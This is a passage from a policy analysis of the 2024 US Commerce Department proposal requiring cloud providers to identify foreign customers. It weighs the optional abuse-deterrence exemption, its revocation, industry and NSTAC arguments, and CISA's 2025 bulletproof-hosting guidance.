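| 7.304, certification and reporting | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 7.305, inspections and audits | Exempt | Still applies | Exempt | Exempt |
| 7.307, special measures | Exempt | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
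| 7.308, AI training reports | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| 7.309, penalties | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |

Lawyers' summaries of the proposal differ on what the exemption covers. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) describes it as relief from the identification requirements. A summary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish notes for clients, refers to exemptions from "the regulations proposed by the rule", which is closer to paragraph (a). The difference may be loose wording, since the JD Supra passage appears under a heading about identification requirements.

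The paragraphs can be partly reconciled if paragraph (a) sets the outer limit of what the Secretary could waive, and paragraphs (b) and (e) describe what a provider would normally get in return for a deterrence program. But even as an outer limit, paragraph (a) probably goes too far. Section 1(c) of Trump's order allows exemptions only from rules issued under section 1, which is about verifying identity, while special measures come from section 2. A provider told that it was exempt from the whole subpart would therefore have had reason to doubt that the exemption covered special measures.

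Section 7.305 requires "all" US providers to maintain a written identification program and to produce it within ten days of a request. If the section still applied to exempt providers, as under paragraph (b), they would have to keep the document that the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary. Commerce can hardly have wanted that, so paragraph (e), which exempts them from the section, is the more sensible version. Under paragraph (e), though, Commerce would also lose its powers to assess compliance and request audits, which are in section 7.305. Those powers were written for identification programs, and Commerce proposed no equivalent for deterrence programs.

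The reporting requirements are also unclear. A provider with its own exemption would be exempt from section 7.304 but still subject to section 7.303, which requires it to report on its foreign resellers' programs by following section 7.304. This most likely means that the provider would stop certifying its own identification program but still submit certifications for any reseller that was not exempt. Commerce would have needed to say so in a final rule. It would also have needed to correct the instruction that an application describe a program consistent with "paragraph (a)", since the program requirements are in paragraph (b), as AGORA's plain-text copy shows.

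On AI training there was no such confusion, and Kelly and Saade also read the exemption as leaving section 7.308 in place. A provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, or of learning that one had taken place. Besides the customer's details, the report would cover:

- the estimated number of computing operations;
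- the expected start and completion dates;
- the training practices and the hardware used;
- the policies for protecting the trained model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs;
- security incidents in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code.

An exempt provider would also have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its foreign resellers reported such training, and suspend service to those that persistently failed to do so.

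### Duties after the exemption

Commerce asked in 2021 whether to grant exemptions once or for limited periods with renewal. In the 2024 proposal, it chose an exemption with no expiry date that the provider would have to keep justifying.

Paragraph (f) requires the provider to update its program as threats change and to notify the Secretary of "significant deviations or changes". Under section 7.309, the provider must also report any material change to the program, or to the business, that may affect the program. A merger would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the hypothetical firm would have to notify Commerce after raising the limit for new customers from five servers to fifty. Commerce did not define "significant" or "material" for this purpose or set a deadline for the notice.

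Every year the provider would also send Commerce a notification with information on its updates, so that Commerce could check that the exemption was still warranted. The provider would do the same for each exempt foreign reseller, and would have to require those resellers to keep their own programs current. Commerce left the contents of the notification almost entirely open. It did not ask for the number of abusive accounts, the time taken to close them or the results of any test. It also did not commit to replying, so a provider that heard nothing would not know whether officials had approved its notification or had not yet read it.

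Under section 7.309, statements in an exemption request would have remained in effect until the provider notified Commerce otherwise, and a false or misleading statement would have been a violation. Suppose a provider wrote that its engineers review every serious alert within an hour, and two years later a staff shortage lengthened the review time to a day. If the provider did not report the change, Commerce could treat the original statement as a current and false claim. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever is greater. For willful violations, the criminal maximum is a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

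Commerce's list of prohibited acts includes failing to implement or maintain an identification program, but has no matching entry for a deterrence program. A provider would therefore risk only its exemption by running a mediocre deterrence program that it had described accurately, but would also risk a penalty if it described its program inaccurately, even if the program was excellent. Careful lawyers would probably have kept applications general, which would have given officials even less information for judging whether a program was robust.

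### Revocation

Paragraph (g), a single sentence, would let Commerce revoke an exemption "at any time, including to impose special measures". It sets no grounds for revocation and does not require Commerce to give notice or reasons. It also gives the provider no chance to correct a fault and no time to set up an identification program instead.

The proposal set out more procedure for Commerce's other decisions than for revoking an exemption. If Commerce found fault with an identification program, it would have to name the specific shortcomings and allow a reasonable time to fix them. A company facing a civil penalty would receive a written explanation and have 30 days to object. A special measure would need an unclassified written determination, would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it, and could not bind providers until 180 days after the determination. The proposal did not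 require Commerce to warn an exempt provider before revoking its exemption, and commenters objected to this omission. Commerce might well have given a warning anyway, since it had little to gain from discarding a program that officials could repair.

A special measure might, for example, forbid US providers to open accounts for anyone in a country where many attackers rent American servers. If an exemption covered special measures under section 7.307, as paragraph (a) implies, Commerce would have to revoke the exemption before the ban could apply to the provider. That reading fits the wording of paragraph (g), but it assumes Commerce can waive special measures, a power that Trump's order does not appear to give it.

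A more practical explanation is that a provider cannot turn away customers from one country without knowing where its customers are. An exempt provider might not know, and revoking the exemption would require it to find out. Under either explanation, a provider with an excellent program could lose its exemption because of what people abroad did on other companies' servers.

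## The case for identifying customers by default

Commerce's freedom to refuse or revoke an exemption comes from Executive Order 13984. Trump ordered regulations that would make providers verify their foreign customers and let the Secretary of Commerce grant exemptions, but he did not say when the Secretary had to grant one. He wrote that the United States "must ensure" that cloud providers verify who opens an account and keep records. In a separate section, he asked the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security how to encourage providers to cooperate with one another and share information voluntarily. He seems to have wanted this cooperation in addition to identification, not as a substitute for it.

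The Bureau of Industry and Security kept identification as the default. Some commenters, whom it did not name, had opposed all exemptions in 2021, and it replied that it had tried to offer a pathway "where such exemption is warranted". A provider that never applied, or whose application was still pending, would have to identify its customers.

### Records that outlast the server

In the preamble, Commerce called identifying information about foreign customers "critical to combating malicious cyber-enabled activities". An attacker can wipe a rented server before giving it up, but normally cannot delete the provider's customer records.

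If a hospital discovers in June that someone copied its patient records in January through a server rented from a US company, another customer may already be using the machine. A provider with an identification program would still have the earlier customer's name, payment source and telephone number, and a log of every connection to the account. Investigators could subpoena these records, find out whether the named person exists, trace the payment and look for the same telephone number at other providers. They might still never find the thief, but they would have leads to follow. A good deterrence program might have caught the theft in January, but if it did not, section 7.306 would not have required the provider to keep any records that could help investigators.

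Another argument for collecting the information by default is that a provider cannot know at sign-up which customers' identities will be needed later, and cannot identify a customer who has already left. It can delete any files it turns out not to need. However, default collection means that providers hold identity files on many innocent people. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) that identity verification is complex and creates new risks.

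Special measures depend on the same information, which may be why Trump's order barred Commerce from imposing any until 180 days after it issued final identification rules. If the biggest providers were all exempt, they could only roughly enforce a ban on customers from a particular country, using billing addresses and internet connections.

It is unclear how much this would help investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasonably wrote that without "effective attribution" the authorities struggle to trace and prevent attacks, but it did not estimate how many investigations had failed for lack of a customer record. It estimated the rule's costs, but said it could not calculate the number of attacks with certainty and lacked the data to put a precise dollar value on the benefits. Nobody has measured the results of keeping records, so the case for it depends on how investigations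 work.

### Providers with little will to look

A deterrence program works only if the provider wants to find abuse. A host that earns money from suspicious customers could write a respectable program, train its staff and set its alert thresholds so high that nothing triggers them, and an official reading the program document might not notice. Missing identity records are easier to spot, because an auditor can ask for a sample of customer files and see whether they exist. Commerce could also have fined a host for missing records, not merely withdrawn an exemption.

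Commerce believed that many providers already collected the required information, and it described the rule as a baseline for the rest. A baseline matters because attackers can choose where to rent, and those who want to avoid identity checks will go to a provider that doesn't require them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made a broader version of this argument when it refused to exclude small businesses from the rule. It claimed that unregulated access, even through small entities, could allow attacks "on the entire network". It did not explain how a small host could endanger a whole network, and the claim looks exaggerated. But attackers can rent servers from small hosts too, so excluding those hosts would have left an obvious gap.

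Exemptions could leave a similar gap, because if attackers learned which companies did not ask for identification, they would have a reason to move to them. An exempt company would in principle be unusually good at catching attackers, so the move might make them easier to catch. That depends on Commerce having chosen the right companies, and its criteria for choosing them were loose.

The strictness of the identification duty would have varied between providers, though. Each provider would design its own "risk-based" checks, and a reluctant one could pick the weakest it could plausibly defend. Commerce asked commenters whether it should require particular methods for all prospective customers, such as verifying an email address or a payment. It also asked whether to refer to federal guidelines on digital identity, and whether it should receive and approve every identification program. Without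 such measures, an indifferent host might comply by filing a passport scan that nobody had examined closely.

### What supporters asked for

Commerce reported that commenters in 2021 "generally supported" verifying the identity of all prospective customers, and that many wanted record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of products. Many also urged Commerce to help law enforcement obtain domain name companies' records, which had become harder to get since the European Union's data protection regulation took effect. Commerce did not act on that request, at least for domain registration, which it left outside the rule.

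The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the Hollywood studios, wanted the strictest version. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*, a news report on the association's 2021 filing, sets out its requests:

- checks that give "a high degree of confidence" that an identity is genuine;
- checks on all customers, including Americans;
- continued checks for as long as the customer uses the service;
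- a tool through which outsiders can report customers with false identities;
- termination for customers who do not correct false details;
- financial penalties for providers that do not comply.

The MPA also wanted the rule to reach well beyond cloud companies, to domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

TorrentFreak reports no view from the MPA on exemptions. The filing predates the deterrence program by more than two years, so it could not have addressed section 7.306. The MPA wanted checks on every customer, so it would presumably have disliked an exemption.

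The MPA also had its own reasons for preferring identification. It counts copyright infringement as malicious cyber activity, although Commerce's definition does not mention infringement. A site can stream pirated films without compromising anyone's computer, so a deterrence program could ignore it. A verified name and address would help a studio that wanted to sue. The MPA's support is good evidence that identity records help people pursue wrongdoers, but weaker evidence that the records would stop hackers.

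In their response to the 2024 proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called customer identification "an important step", despite its limitations. They advised Commerce to go ahead with that part alone and hold back the AI provisions until allies had agreed to complementary rules. They also wanted Commerce to consult providers and revise the rule so that the identification programs would verify identities effectively without a costly burden. In their published summary, they take no position on exemptions.

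Their main reservation was that Commerce has no jurisdiction over non-US providers, so an American rule alone would not achieve the broader goal of keeping malicious actors off the world's cloud services. They therefore recommended that Commerce harmonize its identification requirements with those of allies. An attacker who moved to a foreign host would stop using American servers, which was one of the rule's aims. But US investigators might then need another government's help to get records that they can now get with a subpoena.

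### Stolen identities and willing fronts

The main objection to identity checks is that the attackers who matter most will get past them, as some commenters had already argued in 2021. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), agreed with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services but judged that flaws in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective.

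An attacker can get around an identity check by using a stolen identity, which matches the records a provider might consult because it belongs to a real person. AI-generated documents and faces make this cheaper. An attacker can also pay someone else to open the account with genuine documents, or skip the sign-up by breaking into an honest customer's existing account.

The rule would be especially vulnerable to foreign customers posing as Americans. Once a provider had verified that a customer and all beneficial owners were US persons, the account would fall outside the identification rules, including the requirement to keep records for two years. The provider would first have to exercise "reasonable due diligence", but good forged documents could pass that check. Commerce also asked whether it should require providers to securely delete data on accounts they had determined to be wholly American,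 which would destroy the evidence against any impostor who had passed.

A paid front in the United States might not have to lie about nationality, because Commerce's definition of a US person includes anyone located in the country. If a hacker abroad paid a student in Ohio to rent servers, the student would be a US person and could prove it. The hacker might count as a beneficial owner by controlling the customer, but the provider would first have to find out that the hacker existed.

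Supporters can reply that identity checks are worth having even if some attackers can get past them. An attacker who goes through fifty servers a month, each on a new account, may today need fifty email addresses and a supply of card numbers. With identity checks, the attacker would need fifty plausible identities with matching payment details, or would have to reuse some. Reuse is risky because it links accounts that would otherwise look unrelated. Commerce also planned to ask each provider how it would stop foreign customers who had failed verification from opening another account.

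Even a false identity can leave useful evidence. The owner of a stolen card may complain, and police can question someone who was paid to open an account in their own name. The access log would record the customer's connections whatever name they gave, although a careful attacker would use a VPN to hide where they were connecting from. The log would also help when someone hijacks an honest customer's account, because investigators could separate the intruder's connections from the customer's.

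The reply has two weaknesses. Commerce did not propose a common database of customers, so each provider would hold its own files, and investigators would usually find a reused identity only after obtaining records from several companies. The deterrent is also weaker than in banking, where, as ITIF noted, this kind of check began. A hacker who loses a rented server loses a few dollars and perhaps an hour's work, while a money launderer whose account is frozen can lose the money in it.

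The MPA wrote that malicious actors "almost always misrepresent their identity" to providers, and concluded that providers should verify the names they are given. A skeptic could take the same observation as proof that asking for names is pointless. But the MPA's experience comes from a market where lying was easy because few providers verified anyone, so it cannot show how many liars would get past a serious check.

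Neither side has numbers that would settle whether identity checks work. Commerce did not compare abuse at providers that verify identity with abuse at those that do not, and the commenters who expected attackers to evade the checks were making a prediction. Their objection is most convincing for intelligence services and well-funded criminal groups, which can afford good false identities and are unlikely to be deterred by a passport check. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that checks would deter some less capable attackers and give investigators better leads on others.

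### The 2025 guidance on bulletproof hosting

Official support for customer checks continued after the proposal stalled. On 19 November 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on "bulletproof" hosts, companies that knowingly rent infrastructure to cybercriminals. These hosts do not respond in good faith to subpoenas, court orders or victims' complaints. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was the lead author, and the other agencies included the FBI and the National Security Agency.

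According to CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), bulletproof hosts increasingly resell infrastructure stolen or leased from legitimate hosting companies and cloud providers, which may not know whom they are supplying. A host can also get a new network number from an internet registry in two to five business days and move its malicious addresses there, so blocks on the old number stop working.

The agencies advise internet service providers to establish "know your customer" capabilities, which means collecting and vetting identifying information from prospective customers. They suggest asking for personal data, authenticated proof of identity, bank details confirmed with a one-cent payment, and company information such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for identifying businesses. They also recommend having the customer send a code to the provider, rather than type in one the provider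 has sent. Bulletproof hosts often cycle through email addresses and telephone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so the hosts would fail this test.

The advice is voluntary, and the only legal condition the agencies attach to these checks is that providers follow the relevant privacy laws. Customer checks are one item on a list that also includes analyzing traffic, filtering malicious addresses, sharing threat information and agreeing on a code of conduct among providers. CISA and its partners do not suggest that a provider with excellent monitoring can skip identity checks, but they do not discuss Commerce's exemption either. The guidance therefore supports using both monitoring and identity checks, without settling whether one could replace the other.

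It also has a narrower target than the 2024 proposal. The agencies want to make it harder for a criminal hosting business to lease infrastructure, and some of the suggested evidence, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, makes sense only for companies. That is a good reason to look closely at customers who intend to resell, but a weaker reason to ask for the same evidence from a student abroad renting one small server for a weekend.

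The guidance and the proposed rule complement each other on resellers. A foreign bulletproof host that rented out servers it leased from an American company would have been a foreign reseller under the rule. It would have needed its own identification program, probably even if its American supplier was exempt. A business that sells anonymity to criminals cannot honestly run such a program, so it would have had to deceive its supplier or find another supplier.

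The agencies also write that if bulletproof hosting becomes less effective, cybercriminals may have to move to legitimate providers that respond to complaints and takedown requests. The agencies count that as progress, but those providers would then have more attackers among their customers, including some who had passed the identity check.

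## The case for putting abuse deterrence first

Once an attacker has passed an identity check, the provider can stop them only by noticing what they do with the account. Much of the cloud industry concluded that Commerce had put the proposed rule's requirements in the wrong order. In its view, Commerce should first require every provider to have a good deterrence program, and should make a provider identify its foreign customers only if it lacks one.

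### How far to reverse the default

Commerce's text puts the burden of proof on the provider. The Institute for Security and Technology asked most plainly for the reverse, recommending in April 2024 that "the presumption be flipped". It did not draft alternative text, but presumably a provider with a reasonable deterrence program would start out exempt from the identification duty, and Commerce would have to show that the program fell short before it could demand customer files.

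The Institute acknowledged that Executive Order 13984 constrained Commerce. Trump had ordered identity checks and allowed exemptions from them, so a complete reversal would probably have required a new order. Commerce could have come close to a reversal under the existing order by exempting every provider that met a published standard.

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the government to revise or rescind the order itself. He also asked Commerce to drop the identification duty or narrow it sharply, for instance to customers from countries of concern. He pointed to tools for a deterrence program that federal agencies already have to use, such as log management and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack. Organizations mostly use such tools to protect their own systems, so the tools would probably help more against hijacked accounts than against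 a customer who is the attacker.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large cloud providers, wanted deterrence programs to become the "primary method" of dealing with abuse. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) made a stricter proposal, that Commerce develop best practices with the industry and then require providers to adopt them in place of identity checks. Because Section 7.306 made deterrence programs optional, this would have created a new duty, even for hosts that had not considered applying for an exemption.

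Eleven associations, including CCIA, SIIA, the Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, asked for less in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024). They wanted "greater emphasis" on deterrence programs and a stronger exemption, which could have left the structure of the rule in place. BSA, a software trade association, wanted Commerce to improve both the exemption and the identification requirements.

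The largest cloud companies objected to the identification duty too. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reported that Amazon's cloud division expected the rule to push customers towards foreign providers while "diverting resources from effective efforts". According to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements* (Friedman, 2024), Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", a request to trim identification more than to replace it. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* recorded that Microsoft and Google had argued in 2021 that their existing measures against abuse met the government's aims. NetChoice, an association that represents Google and Amazon, called the identity checks "overly burdensome" in 2024, according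 to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

### One check or a continuing watch

Kelly and Saade make the central argument in their first recommendation, to manage risk over the whole life of an account. They describe Commerce's identification program as mainly a check at enrollment, and expect it to cost a lot without a proportionate reduction in risk. A check at enrollment misses attackers, who can behave well for a month before doing any harm, and accounts that later change hands.

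Hijacked accounts are the clearest case for putting abuse deterrence first. Suppose an architects' office in Leeds opens an account with an American provider, proves its identity, and stores its drawings there for a year before moving them elsewhere and forgetting about the account. Two years later, someone buys the password from a criminal and starts thirty servers. The provider's identity records are complete and accurate, but they identify the architects rather than the person using the account. A provider that monitors its accounts has several chances to notice the hijacking, because a long-idle account is suddenly busy, the login comes from an unfamiliar device, and the office never rented more than one server. The provider can then freeze the servers, telephone the architects and reset the password.

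The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. Attackers also take passwords leaked from one website and try them on others, a technique called credential stuffing. Companies told NSTAC that they use tools to detect it. If identity checks made new accounts harder to open, stolen ones would presumably become more valuable.

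The contrast with identification is slightly overstated, though, because the access logs that the proposed rule required would cover the thirty servers as well as the drawings. But the identification duty did not require providers to check those logs for signs of trouble before an investigator asked for them.

Monitoring can also miss abuse. Kelly and Saade concede that attackers' accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave normally, and a member of their working group said that attackers' workloads are "very light and hard to detect". A server that only relays a spy's traffic needs little computing power and can look like a small company's website. Monitoring therefore probably works best against noisy abuse, such as spam or password guessing, and worst against patient intelligence services, which are also the attackers best able to fool an identity check.

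Voci also quotes figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders in 2023 took 62 minutes on average, and two minutes in the fastest case, to spread from the first machine they broke into. He uses them to show how quickly attackers work, but they also mean that the programs he favors have to respond quickly. A provider that reviews its alerts the next morning would probably be too late to protect the first victim, though it may still protect the next one.

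CCIA also cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid its attacks behind hijacked routers, cameras and other poorly protected devices. CCIA argued that identity checks at cloud companies would do nothing about this. That is true, but neither would a cloud company's deterrence program. Kelly and Saade accept that Trump's order addresses only a narrow part of how attackers hide.

Banks have long both identified their customers and monitored their behavior. Kelly and Saade explain that "know your customer" in banking is broader than a customer identification program. It includes monitoring, which goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, while the term "customer identification program" came in with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 2001. They draw the distinction to show how narrow Commerce's main requirement was. The banking example is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace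 identification with monitoring, because a bank with excellent monitoring still has to identify its customers.

### What identification might crowd out

If identity checks and abuse deterrence both help, the obvious course is to require both. NSTAC itself concluded that no single measure would be enough, and Voci also called for layers of defense. The industry's answer, made by Amazon, CCIA and Voci, was that identity checks would use up money and staff that providers could otherwise spend on stopping abuse. This argument is important because without it, the case against identity checks is only that they do little good, which is a weaker reason to drop them than their doing harm would be.

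SIIA estimated the cost by comparison with banking. It reported that American banks spent $25 billion on know-your-customer compliance in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue. The same share of the US cloud infrastructure industry's $48.6 billion in revenue is roughly $2.5 billion a year. This is probably too high an estimate for Commerce's rule. If Kelly and Saade are right about what "know your customer" covers in banking, the banks' spending includes account monitoring, which is also much of what a deterrence program would involve. Commerce would also have required verification only of foreign customers, although providers would first have had to determine which customers were foreign.

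The filings also did not show that security budgets would shrink. A large company can hire compliance staff without taking engineers off abuse work, though it may choose not to. The argument is stronger for free services. CCIA warned that providers would stop offering many free products, such as protection against floods of junk traffic and the certificates that encrypt connections to websites. A check that costs a few dollars matters little when a customer spends thousands, but it can make a free account lose money. CCIA's prediction may be too pessimistic, since Commerce left room for cheap, risk-based checks, but small charities and local businesses do rely on these free products.

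Privacy is another reason to prefer deterrence. CCIA noted that while the Justice Department was working on rules to keep bulk data about Americans away from hostile countries, Commerce's rule would have companies gather more of it. One of NSTAC's briefers worried that people under authoritarian governments would avoid American services in case their security police learned who they were. But deterrence programs also raise privacy problems, because they monitor honest customers along with the rest. Kelly and Saade acknowledge a tension between watching accounts for odd behavior and giving customers the privacy they expect.

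### How NSTAC reached its findings

The five filings that argued most strongly for deterrence, from CCIA, the Chamber, SIIA, the eleven associations and the Institute, all cite NSTAC's report. When the White House commissioned the report in December 2022, it asked what companies were already doing voluntarily and requested recommendations that kept "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". The assignment therefore leaned towards best practices rather than mandates.

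An NSTAC subcommittee based its conclusions on briefings from officials, company staff, bankers and researchers. It did not count abusive accounts or test any method of detecting them. Four of its findings bear directly on the exemption. The numbering here follows the working draft, which has eleven findings, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy counts ten in NSTAC's report.

In Finding 3, the subcommittee said it thought companies could not quickly and accurately tell foreign abusers from domestic ones. It added that working out who was behind an attack afterwards is more feasible, but often slow and expensive. It also warned that rules aimed only at foreigners would give foreign attackers a greater incentive to look American.

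In Finding 4, NSTAC wrote that the scale of the abuse "is not well understood or documented". Nobody had briefed the subcommittee on a rigorous study of the tradeoffs between policies that try to separate foreign from domestic abusers. Government briefers could not say exactly which type of abuse worried them most. These gaps made it hard to "estimate the value of potential recommendations and solutions", including NSTAC's own.

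In Finding 5, NSTAC nevertheless judged that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and might cause friction with allies. With so little data, it had to rely on the opinions of its briefers, who disagreed. Some officials thought identity checks would make the industry more transparent and improve threat monitoring. Another official admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. Some representatives of the financial sector, where such checks are routine, thought their own were of limited use.

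NSTAC was also judging a more demanding requirement than the one Commerce proposed. Finding 5 refers to collecting national identification information, as Trump's order had required, but Commerce later left out national identification numbers. This change answers part of the privacy objection but makes little difference to the argument that attackers would lie.

In Finding 6, NSTAC noted that some providers already follow good practices against fraud and abuse. It thought wider adoption "should help" and should inform Commerce's rule. In Recommendation 4, it therefore called for a task force of officials and companies to write a framework of best practices, which could serve as the basis for exemptions. NSTAC wanted this done and assessed before Commerce imposed any duty to collect data. The final report is dated 26 September 2023. Commerce proposed its rule four months later without such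 a framework.

Those who cited the report did not always describe it accurately. The eleven associations wrote that NSTAC had recommended establishing an "Abuse Deterrence Program as a better option". NSTAC had asked for a framework that might support exemptions from identity checks, though it said in a footnote that it hoped the broader security measures would prove more effective. SIIA wrote, more cautiously, that the report had found it at best unclear whether identity checks would be useful.

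### The interests behind the argument

The report's critics could see that it served the cloud industry's interests. The Record described it in 2023 as "co-led by Amazon" and as part of an industry fight against a policy that the White House considered crucial for disrupting hackers. The subcommittee's chairs were Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom. Of its 30 ordinary members, seven worked for Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, and two worked for the government. The industry's involvement is not scandalous, because NSTAC exists to give the president the industry's advice. Its briefers also included the FBI, the Justice Department and the Commerce bureau that would write the rule. The full committee passed the draft unanimously, as Edwards (2024) noted in *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic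 Infrastructure*.

The later documents are not fully independent of this one, because many of the same people and organizations were involved. Steve Kelly briefed the subcommittee as a National Security Council official, then joined the Institute for Security and Technology, signed its 2024 comment, and wrote the 2025 study with Saade. Three people from the Institute also briefed the subcommittee, as did Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group that partnered with the Institute on the study and signed the joint letter. All of these sources, including the study, which Microsoft partly funded, agree that deterrence should come first, but much of that agreement comes from this overlapping group. Kelly, at least, had come from a White House that publicly defended identity checks, so his view is not simply that of his funders.

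Providers do have their own reasons to catch abusers. NSTAC points out that abusive customers often fail to pay, so the company loses money as well as its good name. This incentive is weaker when the attacker pays on time with a valid card. But experts told NSTAC that some companies hesitate to look for threats on their own networks, because what they find may lead to legal claims or attract regulators' attention. A rule that put deterrence first would depend on companies overcoming that hesitation, and a deterrence program as Commerce described it gave them no protection from such claims.

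### Whether deterrence programs work

SIIA called the effectiveness of identity checks "wholly unproven" and said that, as far as it knew, no major provider anywhere uses checks like those Commerce proposed. But none of the five filings gives a figure for the abuse that a deterrence program has prevented, and neither do Kelly and Saade. The lack of data that NSTAC reported therefore weakens both sides' claims, and arguably the industry's more, because providers have run anti-abuse programs for years and could have published results. Attackers still get through, but without a comparison nobody can tell how many more would if the programs did not exist.

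Even a good detection rate would be weak evidence by itself that a provider's software works well, because the software may also flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its software flags 90 percent of the abusive accounts and, by mistake, 1 percent of the honest ones. It would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would point to an attacker. The provider could truthfully advertise that it catches 90 percent of abusers, but if it closed every account it flagged, it would also cut off nearly 10,000 innocent customers.

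NSTAC acknowledged that attackers hide among ordinary users, that companies act on judgments "well short of certainty", and that a mistake can seriously harm an innocent business while the company has little legal protection. These risks are a good reason for the cautious first steps many providers take, such as limiting an account while someone investigates. They also mean that a deterrence program harms some innocent customers. An honest customer whose traffic merely looks odd may not know what to explain, whereas one who fails an identity check can produce another document.

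People also disagree about what counts as success. Kelly and Saade accept that records would help investigators, but find it "even more compelling" to keep attackers from setting up on American networks. By that standard, a provider that closes a malicious account within an hour has done its job, though an investigator may see a lost lead. NSTAC says the FBI may prefer attackers to stay on American servers, where it can watch them, while the National Security Agency may prefer them to be abroad, where it has more freedom to collect intelligence. Someone who cares most about catching attackers has reason to put identification first, even if monitoring stops more attacks.

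A trial could measure what identity checks add to monitoring. A provider could select new accounts that its software rates as risky, require full identity checks for a random half, and monitor all of them equally. After six months, it could compare how many accounts in each half were used in attacks, how quickly it caught them, and how many honest customers abandoned sign-up. The trial would not show how useful the identity records are to investigators years later. Some companies already have much of the data they would need in the labelled accounts they use to train their detection software.

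## The case that providers could not rely on the exemption

A provider convinced that monitoring works better than identity checks would still have had to decide whether to seek an exemption it might not get. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated this as an ordinary business decision in which each provider would choose the less burdensome route. Industry groups replied that providers could not compare the two routes because Commerce had left out most of the information they would need to estimate their chances of getting an exemption. CCIA predicted that many companies would therefore invest in identification programs, which it considered ineffective.

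### Waiting for an answer

The duty to identify customers was due to begin about a year after a final rule, whether or not Commerce had decided on a provider's application for the exemption. BSA (2024) objected that the proposal left unclear how long a decision would take and what a provider would have to do in the meantime. If the decision came 14 months after the final rule, an applicant that obeyed the rule would already have paid for the identification program that the exemption was meant to make unnecessary.

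The exemption would have been even harder for new companies to rely on. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a newly established provider must certify its identification program before it gives any foreign customer an account. A start-up hoping for an exemption would have had to build the program first or turn foreign customers away until Commerce replied.

An applicant also had to guess how good its deterrence program needed to be. BSA complained that the necessary controls were unclear, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to know which product risks or capabilities would require a more complex program. Without that guidance, a company could spend too little and be rejected, or spend more than it needed to. Because the proposal did not require Commerce to explain a refusal, a rejected company might have to reapply without knowing whether the problem was its software, its resellers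 or its dealings with the police.

### Losing an approval

Even an approved provider would have faced uncertainty, because Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a provider that lost its exemption would be "suddenly non-compliant for lack of a CIP", or customer identification program. The provider might have thousands of foreign customers whose identities it had never checked, and it could face penalties for failing to maintain an identification program.

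The company could formally contest a fine, but not the revocation. Filing the certification form would not have excused the violation, but it might have helped a little, because a company that had just lost its exemption could use the entries on unverified customers to show officials a plan.

The commenters somewhat overstated how exposed providers would be, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, would also have applied. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition invoked the Act against other parts of the proposal, and noted that courts use it to review regulations under the emergency powers statute. The Act generally requires an agency to give brief grounds when it denies a written request, and it allows courts to compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. An exemption would probably also count as a license under the Act's broad definition,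 in which case the agency would usually have to give written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing it.

However, an agency can skip the notice when public safety or the public interest requires it, and Commerce could easily have made that argument about a cybersecurity program. A provider that sued over a delay might also have waited longer for a ruling than the delay itself lasted. Providers would therefore have had some legal protection, but they could not have relied on it when setting the next year's budget.

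Identification carried some risk too. The Coalition also objected that providers could not know whether Commerce would accept their "risk-based" identity checks until it was too late to change them. But a wrong guess would have had milder consequences than under the exemption, because Commerce had to give providers time to fix a faulty identification program. Kelly and Saade similarly wrote in 2025 that, without firmer assurances, providers would probably see identification as the option with the least compliance risk.

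### A worked example

Suppose a provider would have to spend $1 million on an identification program. Applying for an exemption, including upgrading its deterrence program, would cost $0.3 million, and the provider thinks it has a 60 percent chance of approval. If Commerce refuses, the provider must also pay for the identification program. The average cost of applying is therefore $0.3 million plus 40 percent of $1 million, or $0.7 million, which is $0.3 million less than setting up the identification program without applying.

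Suppose Commerce later revokes half of the exemptions it grants, and those providers must then pay the full cost of identification. Out of 100 such providers, Commerce refuses 40, approves and later revokes 30, and leaves 30 exempt. Seventy therefore pay for identification, so the average cost of applying rises to $0.3 million plus $0.7 million, or $1 million, which eliminates the advantage of applying.

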